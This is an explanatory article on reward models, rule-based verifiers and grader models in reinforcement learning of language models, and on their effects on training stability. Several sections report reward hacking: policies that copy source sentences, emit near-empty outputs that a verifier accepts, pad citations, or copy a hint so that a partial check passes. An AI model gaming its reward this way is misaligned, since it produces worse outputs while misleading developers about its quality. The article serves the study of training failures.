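# Reward models and rule-based rewards in reinforcement learning of language models, and how they affect training stability

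## What a reward source does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers. The scores come from a reward source, which can be a neural network trained on human judgements, a program that checks outputs against fixed rules, or a second language model that grades outputs against written criteria. These scores provide nearly all the information about the goal that enters this stage of training. Scoring errors can therefore become errors in the model, and even perfectly accurate scores sometimes teach it nothing.

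### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for any prompt. In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy produces one or more outputs for each prompt by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The reward source gives every output a score. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become slightly more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones slightly less. The next round starts with the updated policy.

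In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Each summary received a single score, with no credit for individual words. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the same arrangement to requests of every kind. The model receives a prompt and writes one response, the response receives one score, and the episode ends. The paper calls this a "bandit" environment, after the slot machine, which either pays out or doesn't on each pull.

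Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, state the goal in its plainest form, as an expected reward. Written out as a sum, it is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} r(x, y)\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of drawing the prompt *x* from the dataset, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of the output *y*, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy π produces that output. The sum is the average score, with each output weighted by how often it occurs. These weights depend on π, so the outputs that need scoring change as π changes. Late in a run, the reward source may have to score text very different from anything its developers tested it on.

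Imitating a fixed set of examples involves no such feedback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model imitating demonstrations gives every token equal weight, whether the token is good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the score determines whether training raises or lowers each token's probability, and how strongly.

### From score to update

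Most algorithms replace the raw score with the *advantage*, which is the output's score minus the policy's average score for that prompt. If the average is 0.6, an output that scored 0.7 has an advantage of 0.1 and becomes more likely, while one that scored 0.5 becomes less likely even though its score is positive. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so adding a constant to every score cannot make them all more likely. Subtracting the average also makes each update much less noisy. The policy can therefore learn only from differences between scores for the same prompt.

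*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model. In one set of runs with 24-token outputs, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 (in natural-log units), at which a sampled token is about 1.4 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, taking the geometric mean.

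Developers often subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

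*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, limits the size of each policy update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it so that each batch of samples could be reused for several passes, which often led to "destructively large policy updates" with a plain policy gradient. PPO compares the current probability of each action (for a language model, each token) with its probability when the policy sampled it. At the setting that did best in the paper's tests, the objective offers no further gain once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable, or a token with a negative advantage 20 percent less probable. This clipping restrains how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty restrains its total distance from the starting model. PPO normally also trains a second network, the *value function* or critic,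 to predict the expected score from an unfinished output. This prediction serves as the average used to calculate the advantage.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a variant of PPO that drops the critic, which saves the memory for a large network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

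### Three kinds of reward source

Papers use the term "reward model" inconsistently. It usually means a network trained on people's preferences. However, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists a "rule-based RM" beside a "model-based RM", and the rule-based RM is a checking procedure with no trained network. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, first defines the term broadly enough to cover both, then returns to the narrow sense to match earlier writing. It is clearer to keep "reward model" for the trained network and to call anything that scores outputs a "reward source". The useful distinction between reward sources is where the standard of quality is located.

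To train a learned reward model, people compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns to give the preferred output in each pair the higher score. The network can then score any output, even those for which nobody could write a complete test, such as poems or advice. The standard it applies is stored in its weights, and nobody can read it from them.

When the reward source is a program, its code defines the standard for scoring. A checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs a piece of software against a set of tests. These scores are also called *verifiable rewards*, and the checker a verifier. The program applies its rule the same way every time, even in cases its author did not foresee.

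With a grader model, developers write a rule or criterion in ordinary language and prompt a language model to judge whether an output satisfies it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a similar method for open-ended questions, in which the model voted on answers under a "constitution", a set of written principles, and the votes served as feedback. People can read and edit the standard, but how it is applied depends on how the model interprets it.

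These kinds of reward source overlap. DeepSeek-AI also used its trained reward model to decide whether a free-form answer matched a reference answer, which is what a verifier does. Some of the trained reward models in Wu's survey write a critique before or instead of giving a number, much as a grader model does. A single run can also combine a learned reward model with both rule-based kinds, the program and the grader model.

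Rule-based rewards are older than learned ones in this field. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 onward that trained translation and summarization systems on BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count the overlap between a system's text and a human reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead used a learned reward for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips one to two seconds long, and a network learned a reward function from their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using 5,000 comparisons for matching a style and 60,000 for summarization. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written references 61 percent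 of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022, and labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Rule-based rewards then returned for reasoning tasks, most visibly in the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025, which, as Wu recounts, learned from rewards for correct answers and correct format. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, which measure only resemblance to a reference, the newer rules check whether an answer is right.

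### What "unstable" can mean

Training stability loosely means that a run improves steadily toward its goal, but the term is too broad to be useful without a qualifier. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest reward model, as opposed to the policy, "could be unstable". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls its training process "remarkably stable", meaning that the loss had no irrecoverable spikes and nobody had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Wu judges methods without a trained reward model "usually more stable" but doesn't define the term. In policy training, at least four different failures are called instability. They have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

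In **collapse or divergence**, the policy's outputs degenerate or its performance drops sharply within a few updates. The usual causes are steps that are too large and wrong advantage estimates. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below random behaviour. The benchmark supplied the reward directly, without a learned reward model, so a faulty reward cannot explain the failure. The networks were tiny and the numbers do not transfer to language models, but the mechanism has a counterpart there. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function because value updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early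 in training.

A reward **stalls** when the run continues but the score stops rising or never starts to rise. In GRPO, this can happen when every output in a group receives the same score. Each score then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward for that prompt does not change the policy. This can occur even when the scoring is correct, for example when all eight answers in a group are wrong and all receive zero. The group lacks *reward variance*, a spread of scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce for one prompt. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all of eight independent attempts about two times in three. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to roughly 4 percent, which is one reason to use large groups despite the extra compute.

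In **overoptimization**, the reward score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. This happens because the reward used in training is a *proxy* for what the developers want, the *ground-truth reward*, and optimizing a policy hard enough produces outputs on which the two differ. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one model while scoring the results with the other. The two models' scores were similar early in training but diverged at high reward, where the model used for training scored the policy too highly. The second model is also a proxy, so the test can reveal overoptimization but could miss errors that both models share.

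Human ratings can also be a proxy. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization policies that learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The training curve can look normal when this happens, and neither clipping nor a smooth loss prevents it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This method changes the reward source rather than the optimizer.

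**Variation between seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as which outputs the policy samples. Early random choices change the policy, which changes what it samples next, so two runs with identical settings can produce increasingly different policies. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same KL penalty finish at different distances from the starting model, and for some experiments they adjusted the penalty during training to bring each run to a chosen distance. They also left error bars off some of their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness across training runs. When a comparison of two reward sources uses a single run of each, the difference between them may therefore be no larger than the difference between two seeds.

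## Choosing between a learned reward model and a rule-based check

The choice between a learned reward model and a rule-based check depends mainly on what developers can know about the right answer in advance. A program can check the result of an arithmetic problem. A question about history may have an agreed answer that a good response could word in many ways. A request for a poem has no reference answer. Developers commonly use a rule-based check where one is adequate and a reward model elsewhere, because they consider rules harder to exploit. The evidence only partly supports this preference, because rule-based checks also make mistakes, and a policy can exploit some of them as thoroughly as it exploits those of a reward model.

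### Three types of task

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using rule-based checks for prompts whose answers a program could verify and a trained reward model for the rest. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For LeetCode programming problems, a compiler produced feedback by running the code against test cases. The reward model compared free-form answers with a reference where one existed. For prompts without a reference, such as creative writing, it scored the response using only the prompt and the response itself.

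DeepSeek-AI built this reward model from versions of DeepSeek-V3 already trained on written examples. Its training data included the reasoning behind each judgement and the final score, which the developers believe reduces reward hacking on some tasks. They used voting for open-ended questions, and this method made DeepSeek-V3 a slightly better judge. Six votes raised its average on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two responses, from 87.0 to 89.6.

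Whether a task can be checked by rules depends partly on how developers set it up. A mathematics problem becomes checkable if the prompt requires a boxed answer, and a phone task does if a program can inspect the phone afterwards. *GSAR* (2026) compares such hand-written checks with a model-based judge in training an agent that operates a phone. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone use, the starting model completed 26.7 percent of the tasks. Training raised this to 32.8 percent with the rules and 30.2 percent with the model-based reward. The researchers attribute the rules' advantage to their nearly noiseless signal, but AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the two trained agents differ by three tasks. The model-based reward also needed no hand-written rules and took less time overall, because the rules had to query the device repeatedly.

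### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek-AI relied on rules even more heavily in its next models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any written solutions to imitate. Its reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a program determines using the same kinds of checks as for DeepSeek-V3. The format reward depends on whether the policy enclosed its reasoning in designated tags, separate from the answer. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

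R1-Zero's developers left out neural reward models for two reasons. They had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, whether they score the final result or the individual reasoning steps. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a great deal of computation and complicated the training process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 training steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. To avoid reward hacking, a reward model would have had to score nearly all of these sensibly while the policy adapted to its scores. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

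Because the rules covered nothing else, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model remained weak at writing and general questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added another rule-based reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores dropped slightly. The developers accepted the drop because people prefer readable text.

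R1's developers brought back reward models late in training. Only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning included general requests and preference-based rewards, and rules continued to score the reasoning problems. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had compared. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, whereas the safety model also examined the reasoning.

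According to *DeepSeek-R1*, more training steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In an example in its supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. This is good evidence against training for long with a general helpfulness model. It is weaker evidence about reward models built for reasoning, because the helpfulness model had learned only from non-reasoning prompts and had not been trained to recognize a correct program. For reasoning reward models, readers have to rely on the developers' general observation.

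DeepSeek-AI used a language model to judge reasoning outside the reinforcement learning loop. While collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples for a round of supervised training, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some answers with reference answers and kept only those judged correct. A mistake by the judge could put a bad example into the dataset. But the policy was not being updated after every judgment, so it had far less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

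### How errors change the reward

Suppose a check gives 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. It can reject a right answer, which is a *false negative*, or accept a wrong one, which is a *false positive*. Let FN be the share of right answers it rejects and FP the share of wrong answers it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong answer earns FP. The gap between them is:

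$$\Delta = (1 - \text{FN}) - \text{FP} = 1 - \text{FN} - \text{FP}$$

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that common rule-based verifiers for mathematics reject 14 percent of right answers on average. If such a verifier also accepted 2 percent of wrong answers, a figure chosen for illustration, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would be 1 − 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.84. A perfect verifier would have a gap of 1.

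This gap, Δ, determines the size of the advantage. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, its mean score is FP + *p*Δ, so a right answer has an expected advantage of (1 − *p*)Δ and a wrong answer −*p*Δ. If the errors are random, depending only on whether an answer is right or wrong, they multiply both advantages by 0.84 without changing their signs. Training still moves toward right answers, but it needs roughly 40 percent more samples (1/0.84²) to estimate an update equally well. The direction reverses only if FN and FP sum to more than 1.

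Random errors also make single updates noisier, and the way GRPO scales advantages can make this worse. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. A perfect check scores them equally, so the policy does not change. A check with a false-negative rate of 14 percent has a 70 percent chance of rejecting at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, and the update strongly penalizes a correct answer. The effects of these errors cancel out over many groups as long as the rejections are random.

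Systematic errors don't cancel. Suppose the 2 percent of wrong answers that the check accepts all belong to one recognizable kind, which it accepts every time. The averages are unchanged and Δ is still 0.84, but a wrong answer of this kind earns 1, while a right answer earns only 0.86 on average. The policy gains reward by replacing right answers with this kind of wrong one, and the false-positive rate climbs far above 2 percent as it does. An error rate measured before training describes the starting policy's outputs and can be a very poor guide to the error rate later in training.

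False negatives can also be systematic. A check that always rejects one way of writing an answer pushes the policy toward other ways, which may do no harm. But if the check rejects every correct answer the policy can produce for a problem, training stalls on that problem.

### Rules and models in mathematics

To measure these errors, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

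The researchers then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were right, and nearly all of their mistakes came from rejecting right answers. Typically, the rejected answer meant the same thing as the reference answer but used different notation or units, such as 0.5π and 90°, or three hours and 180 minutes. The verifiers accepted only 78 percent of right answers on the hardest dataset and less than 60 percent on a dataset of general science questions. They also rejected a larger share of right answers when the model writing them was stronger, since a strong model solves problems whose answers take more complicated forms. The 14 percent is therefore an average for particular models and datasets, and it could grow as a policy improves.

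Huang and colleagues tried to recover the correct answers that the rules missed by using a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and has a language model recheck only the answers they reject. In training runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which used an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters. The hybrid took about 26 percent more training time. Longer training with rules alone did not close the gap, which suggests that the false negatives did more than slow learning. Some problems probably never contributed because the rules rejected every correct answer to them.

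Next, they fine-tuned the small verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, the share of right answers it caught rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68 to 73 percent. But it was a worse source of reward, and even the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during the run) scored only 55.6. At each checkpoint, the researchers had the policy answer 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o's verdicts as an oracle, a stand-in for the ground-truth reward. The oracle score and the training reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle score fell steeply toward the end of the run, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce meaningless or nearly empty outputs that the verifier accepted as correct.

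The test on ordinary answers had not revealed this problem because ordinary answers contain almost nothing of this kind. Huang and colleagues therefore built a second test from 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer. All the verifiers that write text before giving a verdict were vulnerable to some of these, with or without fine-tuning. One specialized verifier had recognized more correct answers than any other model in the first test, but it accepted up to 28.5 percent of the worthless answers in one category. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1 percent in any of the six main categories. When the researchers trained a policy with xVerify-3B as part of the reward source, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and there was no late collapse. The researchers suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning gives the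 policy more text to influence.

In the second test, the off-the-shelf verifier from the successful hybrid run accepted more than a fifth of the worthless answers in four of the six categories, yet the policy never exploited this flaw during training. Huang and colleagues think the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a verifier that works in one run could fail with a stronger policy, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger than the one they trained.

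### When a program accepts wrong answers

The rules in these mathematics experiments almost never accepted a wrong answer, which explains why the policy did not exploit them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims more broadly that rule-based validation resists manipulation, but that holds only if the rule covers everything that matters. Test cases for a program, for instance, cover only some inputs, so code that passes them can still be wrong.

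Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when a check of this type stays fixed during training. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, so that all its errors are false positives. Let *p* be the share of outputs it accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of right answers is then *p*(1 − *q*), while the average reward is simply *p*. If *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward goes up by half and the share of right answers falls from 30 to 18 percent. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

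$$p\,\dot{q} > (1 - q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs overall.

Two mechanisms can make *q* grow. The first, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, is that each update reinforces wrong answers that pass the check in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. The second, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, arises because one set of weights produces every kind of output, so an update that favours right answers over rejected ones can raise the probability of accepted wrong answers even more. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and outweigh the bias, so a flawed verifier doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In their simulations with a very simple policy, correctness fell throughout when half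 of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 percent were wrong, and rose throughout when 10 percent were wrong.

They also prove that no monitor using only the training logs can tell whether all the outputs a verifier accepts are right or some are wrong. The same verifier would give the same scores in either case, so the logs would have the same statistical distribution. Someone who reads the outputs and recognizes a wrong answer is adding outside information. Without such information, no correction to the training can guarantee fewer accepted errors while also preserving right answers.

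To test the theory on a language model, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to rewrite a sequence of digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two positions and wrong earlier, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then added a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is correct. The correction lowers the probability of the errors found and removes the part of that change that would slow reward growth. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted output and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

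These numbers show how badly a programmed check can fail, but they don't measure how often such failures happen. The researchers designed the flaw and the hint, and 30 percent of the examples they trained the model on before reinforcement learning were wrong answers that passed the check. A production system may start with far fewer such examples.

### Seven deliberately degraded verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error on one task where the true reward can be computed exactly. The task uses access rules, which are programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role or the type of tool. A language model explains a rule's decision by citing the features that led to it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features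 mattered. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (how fully the explanation covers a set of features that would have settled the decision), minus small penalties for excessive length or misstating the decision.

The researchers degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. All runs began from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731. The table gives the final true scores on access rules not seen in training. Where a row has two numbers, they are from two seeds.

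| Verifier used in training | Its fault | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision and ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Rewards relevant features and does not penalize others | 0.692 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
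| Random noise, 15% | As above, with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | As above, with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the current access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model reads which features the text cites | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers both encouraged padding, because neither penalized unnecessary citations and a model that cites nearly everything is sure to include the ones that matter. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the unseen rules reached 0.940 while the true score was 0.667. With the outcome-only verifier, training stalled because almost every output stated the right decision. The scores therefore had no spread, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

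The verifier with outdated rules did no measurable harm, although its scores were well below the true ones. Its errors shifted the overall level of the scores but mostly preserved the order of the outputs, and the advantage depends only on score differences within a group. Before training, the researchers estimated each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, which is no better than chance, 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier, and about 0.02 to 0.04 for the verifier with outdated rules, depending on which rule was missing.

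Arunkumar and colleagues say that noise "dilutes" the signal, but at 15 and 30 percent noise it did more than slow learning, since the final scores were below the starting score. This does not contradict the calculation for a yes/no check. Here the noise affects each of ten features separately, so a 15 percent rate corrupts about 80 percent of outputs. The corrupted features then go into a nonlinear formula, so the average noisy score may not rise and fall with the true one. The optimizer also mattered, since the run with 15 percent noise collapsed to 0.083 in an earlier setup without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update.

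Other experiments from 2026, which Arunkumar and colleagues summarize, fit this picture fairly well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that random error rates of up to 15 percent did little harm when the verifier scored only the final outcome. Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to arithmetic checks and found that the effects on training ranged from delay to collapse. The overall error rate did not predict how severe the effects were. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random errors on grade-school mathematics problems and found false negatives more damaging than false positives. This may be because models answer most such problems correctly, so false negatives affect more outputs.

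In the degraded-verifier experiments, errors in the policy's favour did more damage. The researchers fitted a simple relation to 13 runs:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Here damage is the true score lost compared with exact training, *s* is the selection error, and *u* is the fraction of steps in which scores varied. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that score outputs too highly on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low, probably because generous scoring steers the policy toward bad outputs, while harsh scoring mostly wastes the signal.

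These numbers are not a reliable guide to other systems. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Several planned tests failed to explain the difference, but in one, giving a weak model more initial training clearly increased the damage, from 0.017 to 0.087. The more competent policy was better at exploiting the same verifier, as Huang and colleagues had suspected in their own work.

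### Reward sources in recent models

Developers of recent open-weight models mix these reward sources within a single stage of training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes training on general requests aimed at basic correctness, emotional intelligence, and task-specific quality. Because different kinds of task need different signals, the developers combine rule-based functions with two kinds of model. An *outcome reward model* gives a score directly, and a *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a score or a structured evaluation. According to the developers, rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic check can capture. They say outcome reward models give consistent scores efficiently but are easier to hack than generative ones, which are less consistent.

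This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, in which the verifier that gave its verdict directly was the robust one, but the tasks are quite different. xVerify-3B only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. A model that scores emotional intelligence has nothing to compare the response with, so it can more easily learn to reward a pleasant tone or some other surface feature. Neither finding is a good reason to choose one design for every task.

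Even when a program can check whether an answer is correct, developers must decide what else to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and the length of answers or reasoning, and cites 2026 work by Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi. For open-ended requests, many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader model applies to each response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rubric is still a proxy. The grader can misapply a criterion, and if the criteria omit something that matters, even a perfect grader would reward the wrong thing.

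*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system for training agents that chooses among these sources automatically. Labels on each task determine whether rules, a rubric or both are used to check an attempt, and either type of check gives a score of 0 or 1. If a rule-based check crashes, a language model judges the attempt instead, which protects good work from a broken checker. But if the language model is more lenient than the rules, training can reinforce outputs that crash the checker, so a rising number of crashes would be worth investigating.

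## Training a reward model on human comparisons

When no program can check an answer, developers usually use a reward model trained on human comparisons. The standard procedure comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate written demonstrations, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its outputs, and finally used PPO to optimize the fine-tuned GPT-3 against that reward model. Many later reward models keep the same loss function, and the larger changes have been in the training data.

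### From rankings to a dataset

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when ranking responses and flagging sensitive text, and graded the candidate's written answers to sensitive prompts. The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7.

The procedure needed three sets of prompts. The first had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers, for supervised training. The second had about 33,000 with ranked responses, for training the reward model. The third had about 31,000 with no human labels, which served only as inputs for reinforcement learning. Customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website supplied all of the reinforcement learning prompts and four-fifths of the reward model prompts. The reward model therefore trained on much the same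 kinds of request that it later scored.

For each reward-model prompt, a labeler saw four to nine responses, graded each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. The researchers encouraged ties between similar responses and dropped the tied pairs before training. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one labeler each.

When labelers ranked this training data, they prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later used to judge the policies.

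### The pairwise loss

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer turns the network's internal state into a single number, the score, instead of a probability for every possible next token.

Nobody tells the network what the number should be, since labelers only say which response is better. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, every item has a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability

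$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If each strength is written as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice:

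$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. The gradient that pushes the two scores further apart is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected response, here 0.27. If the difference were 4, the gradient would be only 0.02.

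Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the gap is still 1, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes. The added constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 on one prompt doesn't indicate a better response than a score of 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and states that the result is not an absolute measure of quality. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

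A single score also hides some kinds of disagreement. If half of the labelers strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the best-fitting gap between their scores is zero, just as it is for two responses that everyone finds equally good.

### Why all pairs from a prompt belong together

A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass over this dataset, meaning it fitted the training comparisons closely and did worse on new ones.

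The reward model overfit because the shuffled dataset repeated the same responses. Each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so the same text could contribute to eight separate updates. Some pairs also add little information, such as A and C when a labeler has ranked A above B and B above C. The reward model tended to overfit after one pass through the data, and repeating responses within a pass had the same effect as making several passes.

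The researchers cured this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

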